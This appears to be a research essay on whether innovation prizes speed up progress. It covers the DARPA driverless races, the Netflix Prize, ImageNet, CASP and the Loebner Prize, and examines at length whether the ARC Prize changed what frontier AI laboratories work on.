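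She also thought energy was a good subject for prizes because buyers don't put much value on a very efficient car and nobody was charging drivers properly for the carbon dioxide they emit. Inventors therefore have little financial reason to work on the problem, and a prize can give them one. By contrast, Dossie's ironmasters stood to gain so much from better iron that a premium made no difference. The two cases suggest that prizes have the most effect where markets underinvest, but this is still a plausible argument with examples, because none of these studies compares prizes in neglected and crowded fields.

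### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI as a whole resembles the ironmasters' case. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to earn far more from a better model than any sponsor could offer, so a capability prize adds almost nothing to their incentive to build one.

The harder question is whether the prizes target a part of AI that companies neglect. The ARC organisers would say that companies neglect solving unfamiliar puzzles cheaply. But Anthropic spends billions of dollars a year on serving customers, so it has an obvious reason to want models that do more with less computing. Companies are more likely to neglect methods that look unpromising or would take a decade to produce results. A prize could help if such a method turned out to work, but most presumably won't.

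Khan's finding about who enters should also apply to ARC Prize, which makes entrants publish their methods. For a company, that is a similar sacrifice to giving up a patent. Somebody with a method that would be worth a lot to a laboratory will probably sell it, start a company or take a job instead of entering. The comparison is weaker for academics and students, who usually publish anyway and so give up very little. A contest may get their best ideas.

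The finding that prestige has a stronger effect than cash probably applies to AI too. AI companies can use a verified score much as a Victorian manufacturer used a medal, and laboratories that can't enter the ARC contest but still publish their ARC scores resemble the inventors who never competed but were still influenced by prizes. The effect of prestige may be weaker in AI, because a farmer in 1860 had few other ways to judge a reaper, whereas a company choosing a model can look at dozens of benchmarks or try the model for a few dollars.

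The percentages don't carry over to frontier AI. The 16% increase in patents amounted to a handful of machines in a small industry. The 37% increase in new entrants was for academic topics, where scientists have a lot of freedom to choose what they work on. Researchers at a frontier laboratory have less freedom, because a large experiment needs computers that the company could use for something else. The estimates are a better guide to how a contest could affect a small open research topic, such as program search on grid puzzles, where a few dozen extra people might be a large increase.

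## Did earlier AI contests change the course of the field?

AI researchers have been running contests since the early 1990s, and some are old enough that we know what followed. Five of them offered very different amounts of money. The US military paid $2 million for a robot car that could cross a desert, and Netflix paid $1 million for better film recommendations. Hugh Loebner, a businessman, offered $100,000 for a computer that could pass as a person. The organisers of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and CASP, a protein-structure contest, offered little or no cash.

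### Robot cars in the desert

On 13 March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles set off from near Barstow, California, on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, travelled about 7 miles, so nobody won the prize. DARPA later said it had wanted to reach people outside the usual defence contractors, and had hoped that such vehicles would eventually replace soldiers in supply convoys (DARPA, 2014).

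The agency doubled the prize and held a second race, over 132 miles, in October 2005, 19 months after the first. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours, about 11 minutes ahead of one from Carnegie Mellon, and all but one of the 23 starters beat the previous year's best distance. DARPA (2006) told Congress that the competitive environment had produced this improvement, but it had an interest in saying so, because its legal authority to award prizes was due to expire in September 2007.

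In 2007 DARPA held the Urban Challenge, a 60-mile drive around a disused air base in which the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and avoid other moving cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million first prize. DARPA had also given eleven of the teams development contracts worth up to $1 million each, so this was no longer a pure prize contest.

The races also cost DARPA much more than the prize money. It spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 event, on top of the $2 million prize. Even if contestants spent $50 for every dollar of prize money, as estimated for the Grand Challenge, their $100 million would be only about ten times what DARPA spent.

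### Would Google have built its cars anyway?

The best evidence that the races sped something up is how little was happening in the field beforehand. In *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chris Urmson, who led the technical work on Carnegie Mellon's 2007 winner and then joined Google, writes that by 1997 cars combining a neural network with a simple radar could already drive thousands of miles. Much of the work on ordinary roads then faded. Research funding moved to the military, while carmakers slowly turned parts of the technology into driver-assistance features. Urmson thinks the announcement of the Grand Challenge in 2003 brought the researchers back. Carnegie Mellon (2010) reported his recollection that most roboticists had considered the race "too hard". If nobody else was about to solve the problem, a contest could have brought the solution much sooner.

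Several DARPA Challenge participants went on to work on Google's self-driving project, which started in 2009. Google announced the project on 9 October 2010, according to Boulton (2010), *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*. In the announcement, quoted in Memex's *What Google’s driving at*, the company wrote that it had gathered "some of the very best engineers from the DARPA Challenges". It named Urmson; Mike Montemerlo, who had led the software work on Stanford's 2005 winner; and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle. Sebastian Thrun, the Stanford team's leader, ran the project. Carnegie Mellon counted eight people with ties to the university on a team of roughly 15, though they had not necessarily taken part in the races.

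Some of the hardware also came from the contest. Team DAD, a small entrant from Morgan Hill, California, covered only 26 miles in 2005, but its vehicle carried a spinning sensor with 64 lasers. The brothers behind the team owned Velodyne, a loudspeaker company, and turned the sensor into a product. Teams used it in the Urban Challenge, where it took over a million distance measurements a second, and Google's cars had a similar revolving laser on the roof. Velodyne had no obvious reason to build a laser scanner for cars, so without the race this sensor would probably have come later, or from someone else.

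Self-driving cars would arguably have come without the contests. Congress had already set a goal for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, so the armed forces would have paid for some of this research anyway. Computers, cameras and satellite positioning were all getting cheaper. Google had a great deal of money and, as the software engineer and writer Brad Templeton noted, a strong interest in autonomous vehicles. The engineers it hired were skilled before the contests began. Montemerlo, for example, finished his doctorate in robotics in 2003, before the first race. But Google did use the contests to find people to hire.

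Most popular accounts give the DARPA races a large share of the credit. Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* dates the acceleration in self-driving to the races, while R&D World traces today's robotaxis "in part" to the congressional goal behind them. These accounts rely mostly on the order of events. A fair guess is that the contests brought serious commercial work forward by a few years, but it is unclear how much of that lead survived. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, 13 years after the last race. In that time, other obstacles such as rare traffic situations and safety testing could have erased most of the early start.

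### What the race did to its entrants' research

Accounts of the desert races usually cover only the people who took part, but Sigurdson's 2021 doctoral thesis in economics compares scientists who took part in the 2005 race with similar researchers who did not. Using data on more than 1,600 scientists, he compared how much each group's publishing changed after the race, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups.

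Over the next ten years, the participants wrote with 31% more distinct coauthors a year than the comparison group, or about four extra people. More of these coauthors worked in other disciplines, and the increase didn't come mainly from participants writing with one another. The effect was strongest at prestigious universities.

This is partly because the participants published more. They wrote about two extra papers a year, while the comparison group wrote about five in total. Since they wrote 40% more papers, a 31% rise in coauthors doesn't suggest larger teams on each paper.

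The main worry is that professors who were about to expand their laboratories were more likely to enter a robot race, and would have gained coauthors without it. Sigurdson repeated the comparison using only the non-participants whose earlier records made them most likely to enter, and again without the top teams. The results were broadly similar, though their size and statistical significance varied. Neither check can account for plans that hadn't yet shown up in publications.

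Sigurdson also tested whether the race changed what roboticists read. He took the papers cited in a journal's post-race special issue by participants, kept those published before DARPA announced the prize, and compared them with other robotics papers from the same period. Afterwards the cited papers gained 18% more citations than the others, or 36% more if he counted only journal articles, but the margins of error were very wide.

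Sigurdson suggests that a prize can help a field recognise its breakthrough ideas, because everyone can see which approach wins. This is plausible, and it would be a real form of acceleration. However, the participants chose their references after seeing which methods worked in the desert, and papers on methods that work tend to gain citations eventually, with or without a race. Sigurdson's comparison therefore can't show whether the race changed the direction of research or only picked out papers that were already gaining recognition. He also didn't measure how much sooner anyone built a working car.

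### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could beat its film-recommendation software by 10%. Contestants had to predict how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. Netflix scored them by root-mean-square error:

error = √(average of (predicted stars − actual stars)²)

The Netflix Prize scored entries by root mean squared error, which penalizes one large error more than several small ones that add up to the same total. Netflix's own software scored 0.9525 on the test ratings, and an entry needed 0.8572 or less to win.

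Netflix also released about 100 million real ratings from some 480,000 customers, when most academics had been working with no more than a few million. More than 40,000 teams signed up. In July 2009, after almost three years, two teams reached the same score, 0.8567. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of several teams, won the money because it had submitted about 20 minutes before its rival.

Netflix never used the system that won its million-dollar prize. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained why on the company's blog in 2012. In the contest's first year, researchers at AT&T won a $50,000 progress prize with a blend of 107 algorithms, which took them over 2,000 hours. Netflix took the two best algorithms, rebuilt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings, and put them into use. The final winning blend was more accurate, but not by enough to justify the engineering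 work. Netflix was also moving from DVDs to streaming by then, and could see what people watched as well as how they rated it.

One of the two algorithms was a small neural network. The other, matrix factorisation, gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers, and predicts a high rating when the two lists match well:

predicted rating ≈ p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

The p values describe the customer and the q values describe the film. One pair of numbers might end up measuring how much a customer likes action films and how much action a film has, but the computer finds the numbers itself, and they often have no clear meaning. Simon Funk, an independent programmer, described a simple way to find them on his blog two months into the contest. Other teams copied him, and for years matrix factorisation was the standard method in recommendation research.

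Matrix factorization, the method popularized by the Netflix Prize, would probably have caught on without the contest. Researchers had applied closely related mathematics to film ratings by 2000, and online shops had good reason to improve their recommendations. The contest may have sped up adoption by a year or two by putting thousands of people to work on one dataset. Netflix could have released the ratings without offering prize money, and many of the academics would surely have used them. The money brought publicity, and the progress prizes required winners to publish their methods.

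Two researchers showed that they could identify some customers in the Netflix contest data by matching their ratings with public film reviews, and in 2010 Netflix cancelled a planned second contest after a privacy lawsuit. None of this had much effect on general AI, because film recommendation was a small, separate field.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

The ImageNet challenge, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, had no large cash prize. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored the systems on photographs whose labels they kept secret. A system could make five guesses about each photograph, and the main score was how often all five were wrong.

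The best error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto brought it down to 15.3%, while the next-best team reached 26.2%. Their system, AlexNet, was a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers, which they trained for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Most entrants used similar networks the following year, and by 2015 the winning error rate was under 4%. Google bought the three researchers' company in 2013, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

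ImageNet has as good a claim as any contest to have changed the course of AI, but neural networks were already outperforming older methods in speech recognition. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu, at Microsoft, used one to cut the share of words transcribed wrongly in recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. In 2012 Hinton and researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint paper recommending the approach, and Google was putting it into Android phones. These companies would have kept investing in neural networks even if nobody had entered one in ImageNet.

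Computer vision was moving the same way. In 2011 a Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber won a traffic-sign recognition contest with neural networks that ran on graphics cards. In June 2012, a few months before AlexNet, a team at Google reported a large gain on a harder version of the ImageNet task. With at least three groups so close, somebody would probably have produced a result similar to AlexNet's within a year or two.

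ImageNet's contribution was a result that sceptics couldn't easily dismiss. Many vision researchers distrusted neural networks, and they would have objected to the test if a team had reported a huge gain on one it chose itself. But the ImageNet organisers did the scoring, on unseen images, and the winner's lead was several times the previous year's progress. That probably explains why the field switched to neural networks within about a year.

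The dataset may have mattered even more than the contest. A network as large as AlexNet memorises its training examples if it has too few. Fei-Fei Li's group had published ImageNet in 2009, before the contest began, and paid tens of thousands of online workers to label the pictures. Speech researchers also had shared recordings and tests, which US government agencies had supported for decades. In both fields, neural networks won on tests that people already trusted, and in speech this happened without a famous annual contest.

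### CASP and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape. Biologists want to predict the shape from the order of the molecules, because measuring it in a laboratory can take months or years. CASP, a contest with no prize money, has tested such predictions every two years since 1994. Entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

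For over twenty years the entrants made slow and uneven progress. In 2018 DeepMind entered AlphaFold, which made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest proteins, compared with three for the next team. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory measurement. DeepMind later published predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

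DeepMind didn't need prize money, but CASP may have influenced its choice of problem. Hassabis, who runs the company, has often said that he looks for problems with a clear objective and either a lot of data or a good simulator. For protein folding, CASP provided a blind test that biologists trusted, and a public archive held well over 100,000 measured structures, which had cost public funders billions of dollars. Hassabis had been interested in protein folding since he was a student, so DeepMind might have tried it without CASP, though it would have had a harder time convincing biologists.

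Academic groups were also making progress. Jinbo Xu, in Chicago, had shown before 2018 that deep neural networks improved predictions of which parts of a protein touch each other. In July 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published a system that came close to AlphaFold's accuracy, but the group had seen DeepMind outline its method the previous December. So it's hard to say how long the academics would have taken alone, though the gap between DeepMind's 2020 result and everyone else's suggests several years.

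Even if CASP helped bring AlphaFold forward, AlphaFold is a specialised system that didn't make general models much more capable. The people who built it might otherwise have worked on general AI, so CASP may have drawn a little effort away from the frontier.

### The Loebner Prize

In 1990, Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person. Judges typed messages to a mix of people and programs, then ranked them by how human they seemed. Each year the most human-like program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?*, a paper on three twentieth-century contests, mentions the Loebner prize alongside prizes for nanotechnology and private spaceflight as examples of renewed interest in offering prizes.

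The Loebner Prize began in 1991 and got plenty of press, but most researchers ignored or disliked it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, offered $100 to anyone who could persuade its sponsor, Hugh Loebner, to end it. In the first contest, five of the ten judges took the winning program for a person. The program's topic was whimsical conversation, so its odd replies looked like jokes.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, published the best-known criticism of the Loebner Prize, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, in 1994. He thought a prize could help only when the goal was just beyond the reach of existing technology. In Leonardo da Vinci's time, he argued, a yearly prize for the best attempt at human flight would have gone to people who jumped with the help of springs, and nobody would have learned much about flying. Loebner's entrants similarly relied on stock replies and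 deliberate evasions.

The last Loebner Prize contest took place in 2019, and nobody ever won the $100,000 grand prize. Large language models have since reached Loebner's goal or come very near it. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, judges who talked to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The prize contributed almost nothing to these models, which other researchers built from work on translation and text prediction.

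### With and without cash

| Contest | Purse | Who else was working on the problem | What the organisers supplied | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA races, 2004–2007 | $1 million (unclaimed), then $2 million twice | Few groups on ordinary roads, more with military funding | A fixed course with a public result | Google hired leading entrants |
| Netflix Prize, 2006–2009 | $1 million | Some academics, and online shops | 100 million ratings and a hidden test | One method became standard, and Netflix used two early algorithms |
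| ImageNet, 2010–2017 | No large purse | Many vision groups, but few with neural networks | 1.2 million labelled images and a hidden test | The field switched to neural networks |
| CASP, since 1994 | None | Dozens of academic groups | A blind test of unpublished structures | DeepMind entered and largely solved the problem |
| Loebner Prize, 1991–2019 | $100,000, plus small yearly awards | Most language researchers, who stayed away | Judges' impressions | Very little |

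Larger prizes did not go with larger advances in these contests. ImageNet and CASP, which offered no significant cash, came before the largest changes in their fields, while the Loebner Prize offered more than either and achieved the least. Researchers' trust in what a contest measured fits the results much better. Vision researchers trusted ImageNet scores, biologists trusted CASP scores, and a car that finished the DARPA Grand Challenge had plainly driven itself across the desert. Few researchers thought the Loebner Prize's test, fooling a judge for a few minutes, measured intelligence.

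A contest without prize money can still be expensive to run. Somebody paid to label the ImageNet photographs, and CASP relied on laboratories that had spent months measuring each protein. A sponsor with $1 million might achieve more by building a good dataset and test than by offering the money as a prize, at least in a field where people want to publish anyway. A prize can be more useful when taking part is expensive. A team needs a vehicle to enter a desert race, and the promise of $2 million and television coverage probably helped persuade Volkswagen and the other sponsors to pay for Stanford's car.

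Even there, the effect of cash is hard to separate from the effect of fame. When DARPA doubled the prize, applications rose from 106 to 195, and 160 of the 195 teams were new. But newspapers had covered the 2004 race widely, and the new teams may have thought they could win because the best robot had traveled only 7 miles.

The number of groups working on a problem affects a contest's influence in two ways. If many groups are close to an answer, as with neural networks in 2012, a contest can't bring it forward by much. But a crowded field can also adopt the result quickly, because thousands of people already have the skills to use it. Fewer groups were working on self-driving, so the races could bring progress forward by more, but it took a long time to turn the results into anything people could use.

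Timing seems to matter more than any of this. CASP had run for 24 years before DeepMind entered, and ImageNet's entrants made only modest progress in the contest's second year. The rules hardly changed in either contest, but researchers gained faster graphics cards and better ways to train neural networks. It looks as if a contest can speed up the use of a nearly ready technique but does little while the technique is missing.

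### Contests that nobody remembers

All of this comes from five cases, and people remember four of them because something important happened afterwards. People rarely write histories of contests that led nowhere. The fifth, the Loebner Prize, is probably remembered because Minsky and others made fun of it.

Other collections of cases also consist mostly of prizes that were won. Kay's report on how governments can use prizes covers the Ansari X Prize, the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge and the DARPA races, and all three had winners. AI Impacts (2022), a research group, spent 10 to 12 hours on a table of prizes for technical and intellectual goals, which it describes as incomplete. Almost every row is marked as awarded or ongoing, and none as failed. The table lists the 2004 and 2005 Grand Challenge races as one prize with the outcome "Awarded", which hides the fact that nobody won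 the first race before Stanford won the second. The table also omits the Google Lunar X Prize, which offered $30 million for private Moon landings and ended in 2018 without a winner.

In 2017 the Czech company GoodAI pledged $5 million for a series of contests meant to lead towards general AI. That is more than twice ARC Prize's purse for 2026, but people rarely mention the contests when they argue about whether capability prizes work.

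If most contests have no visible effect on the field, a sponsor planning a new one should expect less than these five cases suggest. We don't know how much less, because nobody seems to have tracked a full set of AI contests from their announcement, including the failures. We could also be underestimating the influence of contests, because some effects may have gone unrecorded. For example, a student might have got an idea from a small contest and used it at a laboratory five years later.

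The cases are also old. In 2012, three people with two gaming graphics cards could produce the best image-recognition system in the world, but no contest team could train the best general model today on a similar budget.

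## Did the ARC Prize change what frontier laboratories worked on?

Contest teams can no longer train the best general models, so a prize can now affect frontier progress only by influencing the companies that can. The ARC Prize is the best current test of whether a prize can do that by drawing attention to a problem. Chollet published the puzzles in 2019, almost five years before the first million-dollar contest, and contestants and laboratories have since published enough scores to compare the two groups year by year.

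### Two timelines

The program that won the 2020 contest used brute force. It tried combinations of small, hand-written grid operations, such as cutting out a shape or filling it with colour, until one combination turned every example input into the matching output. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Most leading entries worked this way for the next three years, including in the two ARCathons, $100,000 contests hosted by Lab42, a non-profit laboratory in Davos. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop et al., 2024) reports that the best score had reached only 33% by the end of 2023.

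| Period | Contest | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20,000 contest, about 20% on the original puzzles | OpenAI's GPT-3 scores 0% |
| 2022–2023 | Two ARCathons, 33% | Google publishes chain-of-thought prompting, and the first reports appear of OpenAI's reasoning work |
| 2024 | First ARC Prize, June to November, 53.5% | OpenAI previews o1 in September (18%) and o3 in December (75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing) |
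| 2025 | 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| 2026, to early October | First interim prize for the ARC-AGI-3 games | Claude Opus 5 scores 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on the games, and GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on the games |

The two columns are based on different hidden puzzles, and the organisers suspect that some sets are harder than others, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

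Contestants had the best scores until the end of 2024. When that year's contest closed in November, GPT-4o scored 5% with a plain prompt, far behind the winning entry. Less than six weeks later, o3 had outscored every contestant, and the laboratories have stayed ahead since.

The contestants' own progress was also smaller than it looks. The best single entry in 2020 solved only 20% of the hidden puzzles, but the 2020 entries together solved 49%, only slightly less than the 2024 winner. Solving that many with one program was still an achievement, but many of the original puzzles had never needed a new idea.

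The 2026 contest is still open, and the only official result so far is for the first interim prize, which covered entries up to 30 June. ARC Prize gave first place to Tufa Labs, whose entry plays each game by writing and running small Python programs. It uses Qwen 3.6, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the next two entries use Google's free Gemma model. Tufa Labs reported that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images of the game, and that hand-made tools made the results worse. In this case the laboratories influenced the contest, because entries improved when companies released better models.

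### Which ideas came first

The most important idea, letting a model reason at length before it answers, came from the laboratories. Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. In May 2023, OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which showed that a checker trained to judge every step of a maths solution picks out correct solutions better than one trained only on final answers. That November, Reuters reported that an internal OpenAI project called Q* could solve school-level maths problems, and that some staff thought it might be a breakthrough. *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's own paper, traces o1 back to Q* and a later project called Strawberry.

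The ARC Prize opened on 11 June 2024, and OpenAI released its preview of o1 about three months later. The contest can't have started the work behind o1, because the press had reported on that work seven months before the contest opened. Nothing public suggests that the contest sped up the last stage either, though in theory it could have.

Yet when ARC Prize reviewed its first contest, it described a "massive vibe shift" in the field, "in part catalyzed by ARC Prize", and gave as examples o1 and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements. DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July, only weeks after the contest opened. If the organisers mean that the prize helped produce these two systems, the dates make that unlikely. The claim is easier to believe about outsiders, such as students and start-up founders who had assumed that bigger models would be enough.

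The organisers could make a better argument from the benchmark's earlier history. Chollet suggested in 2019 that a neural network should guide a search through possible programs, and he thinks o3 does something similar, with chains of thought in place of programs. But this argument would credit his papers and puzzles, which were public before the million-dollar prize was offered. DeepMind had also combined neural networks with search in AlphaGo, its Go-playing system, in 2016. ARC Prize notes in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that Hassabis had hinted at this kind of work on language models in June 2023, and admits that it could only speculate about how o3 works.

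Contestants have a stronger claim to credit for test-time training. A language model's training normally ends before anyone uses it. With test-time training, the contestant's program trains the model a little further on each new puzzle. It makes many variants of the puzzle's few example pairs (by rotating the grids or swapping the colours, say), adjusts the model on those variants, and then has it predict the answer. The 2024 winners, a team called the ARChitects, also chose between candidate answers by preferring one that the model gave consistently across altered forms of the same puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that, without test-time training, no system that predicted the answer grid directly scored above 11%.

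Even test-time training predates the million-dollar ARC Prize. Yu Sun and colleagues at Berkeley published the method in 2020, for image recognition. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, of a team called MindsAI, applied it to the ARC puzzles in 2023, when the available prize was the ARCathon's $100,000. The organisers claim only that the ARC Prize popularised it. MindsAI didn't publish its 2024 version, so other teams had to write their own, and they learned from the leaderboard mainly that the approach worked. That probably brought open versions forward by some months. But in 2024 the organisers expected commercial systems to adopt test-time training only from 2026, because it is hard to build into a product.

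The organisers also claim credit for the refinement loop, in which a program proposes an answer, checks it against the example pairs, uses the errors to write a better one, and repeats. One 2025 entrant, Jeremy Berman, evolved plain English instructions this way, while another, Eric Pang, evolved Python programs and saved useful pieces for later puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) says the contest "catalyzed" several such methods that are now open source.

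This is plausible as a claim about open source, since the contest paid people to publish, but it would be much weaker as a claim about the frontier. DeepMind had already published FunSearch in December 2023. In FunSearch, a language model writes programs, a checker scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Chollet and colleagues also define refinement so broadly that it includes test-time training and the chains of thought inside commercial models. By that definition, the laboratories were using refinement before the contest opened.

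Some of the 2025 papers seem more novel. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical chatbot, and repeatedly revises a draft answer. It solved 45% of the original puzzles and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of the original puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. It isn't clear that either approach works on problems much larger than grid puzzles, and the Tiny Recursive Model built on an earlier model from outside the contest.

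### What the laboratories did for the test

OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles (about 300). This was within the rules, because Chollet had published those puzzles for training. OpenAI staff said the puzzles were a tiny part of the model's training data and that the company had done no special work on ARC. The foundation couldn't test a version that hadn't been trained on the puzzles, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they helped.

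The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 doesn't settle the question. ARC Prize reported that OpenAI hadn't trained this version directly on the puzzles, but OpenAI had also added image input, tuned the model for products and reduced the computing it could use on each task. Any of these changes could explain a difference in score from the earlier version.

OpenAI also gave the puzzles a great deal of publicity. At OpenAI's announcement of o3, the foundation presented the model's scores alongside Sam Altman and Mark Chen, the company's head of research. By the end of 2025, the four largest American laboratories had all reported ARC scores. They had shown little interest in the puzzles before the prize, so the prize may explain the change.

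Another explanation is that laboratories advertise good scores. No company would have wanted to announce the scores of 0% or 5% that models got from 2020 to early 2024. Once an OpenAI model scored 75.7%, the company had an impressive result to announce, and competing laboratories had a reason to publish theirs. This would probably have happened a little more slowly without the prize, because fewer people would have recognised the test's name.

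The clearest case of a laboratory doing extra work for the test came in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and OpenAI wrote that the low scores had left its staff "puzzled". They found that the foundation's software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. They reran the games with two settings that OpenAI already sold to customers, one that kept the reasoning from move to move and one that summarised old material that would otherwise have been cut off. The score rose to 38.3%.

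The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Opus 5 had just scored. The comparison is probably unfair to Opus 5, because the 38.3% seems to come from the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones used for Opus 5's score. OpenAI said that its settings tripled the score, and 38.3% is about three times the 13.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol got on the public games.

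OpenAI's complaint led the foundation to change its test, which seems to have had less effect on OpenAI. At launch in March, the foundation said that official scores would use no harness, because a truly general system shouldn't need one. After OpenAI's post, Chollet said that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but software written for the games was not. By September the foundation was testing GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model keep notes, and the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories, much like the two settings OpenAI had used. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, its scores with the two harnesses differed by 36 points. OpenAI's staff presumably spent days or weeks on this, but the two settings already existed, so we can learn little from the episode about OpenAI's research.

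Chollet and colleagues also reported in 2024 that several large corporate laboratories had set up internal teams to work on the puzzles. If the teams were large, this would be the best evidence in the dispute, because it would show companies moving researchers to a problem that a prize had made famous. But the organisers didn't name the companies or say how many people were involved. One visible example is the team from the chip company NVIDIA that won the 2025 contest, though NVIDIA isn't a frontier laboratory in the sense used here.

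### The test without the money

The laboratories couldn't win the prize money with the models that set these records, because the ban on internet access kept those models out. The 2025 rules, described in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), also gave each entry only 12 hours on four modest graphics chips to solve 240 puzzles. In July 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a score other models had already matched. The laboratories have therefore passed the 85% mark for which the foundation once offered $700,000, and they did so for reasons other than the prize money.

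OpenAI's spending on the o3 test shows how little the prize money could have mattered to it. OpenAI directed the foundation to run the test, in which the high-compute version made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. At list prices, the foundation's two runs of that version would have cost about $1.2 million, which was twice that year's grand prize and more than the contest could pay. OpenAI's own costs were surely lower.

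The 2024 contest also included a rough test of how much cash prizes matter. Alongside the paid contest, the foundation ran a second leaderboard that allowed internet access and commercial models but paid no prizes for scores. The best score on it was 53.6%. In the paid contest, the winner scored 53.5% and MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%. People clearly put serious work into the unpaid leaderboard.

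Comparing the paid and unpaid leaderboards suggests that the direct promise of money had little to do with how good the entries were. MindsAI's decision to give up a $25,000 first prize to keep its method private fits this. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, though, because entries on the unpaid leaderboard could use about 1,000 times as much computing power. One of the leading teams on the unpaid leaderboard also won $20,000 for its paper, and everyone who entered that leaderboard benefited from the publicity around the million-dollar contest.

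The prize money may have mattered more as advertising. A $1 million contest makes a better headline than a set of coloured grids, and Knoop had expected a large prize to make the puzzles better known. Nobody won the grand prize in 2024 or 2025, and the other prizes listed for winners total less than $150,000 in each year, so the foundation got the publicity of a million-dollar offer for a small fraction of that amount.

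If prize money works mainly as advertising, other advertising might work as well. The foundation also maintained the hidden puzzles, tested new models quickly and explained the results in public, which laboratories would have found useful even without a prize. It is hard to say how much of ARC's fame came from the prize money and how much from the puzzles being easy for people but very hard for the models of 2024.

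### Better at the games, or better in general

A laboratory can raise its score by making a more capable model or by training on the test's format. The foundation originally thought that hiding the test puzzles would prevent this kind of training. Reasoning models weakened that protection. A laboratory can ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same type, have it solve them, keep the solutions that an automatic checker confirms, and train on the reasoning that led to them. After millions of rounds, a new hidden puzzle is likely to resemble something the model has practised.

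The foundation believes that something like this has happened with both sets of grid puzzles, though it can't tell whether any company intended it. Its evidence is a transcript from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and no mention of ARC or colours, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the puzzles use for those numbers.

This shows that the model was trained on ARC material, but the laboratory may not have intended it. The puzzles are public, and contestants have released many similar ones, including a set of 400,000. A company that trains on most of the internet would pick them up without trying. The contest may therefore have raised the laboratories' ARC scores simply by putting practice material on the web, without making any model better at anything else.

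The foundation made the ARC-AGI-3 games harder to practise for by giving the hidden games mechanics that overlap little with the public ones. In its own experiments, it tested a harness that Duke University researchers had built around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but the model still scored 0% on another. Public scores are easy to inflate because developers can study the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 99% on the public games without retraining, by having existing models write out each game's rules as a program and test it. The foundation hasn't verified the score.

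Scores on the hidden games stayed near zero at first and then rose quickly. The best model scored 0.5% at launch in March, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described the foundation's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The models often noticed what a single button did but failed to work out the whole game, and they mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, Opus 5 reached 30.2% in late July, and Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

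The scoring formula makes the rise look steeper than the improvement in play. For each level that a model finishes,

level score = (moves by the person ÷ moves by the model)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. So a model that halves its moves quadruples its score. The foundation also stops a run that takes five times as many moves as a person would, and an unfinished level scores nothing. A model that went from slightly too slow to slightly fast enough would seem to have improved enormously.

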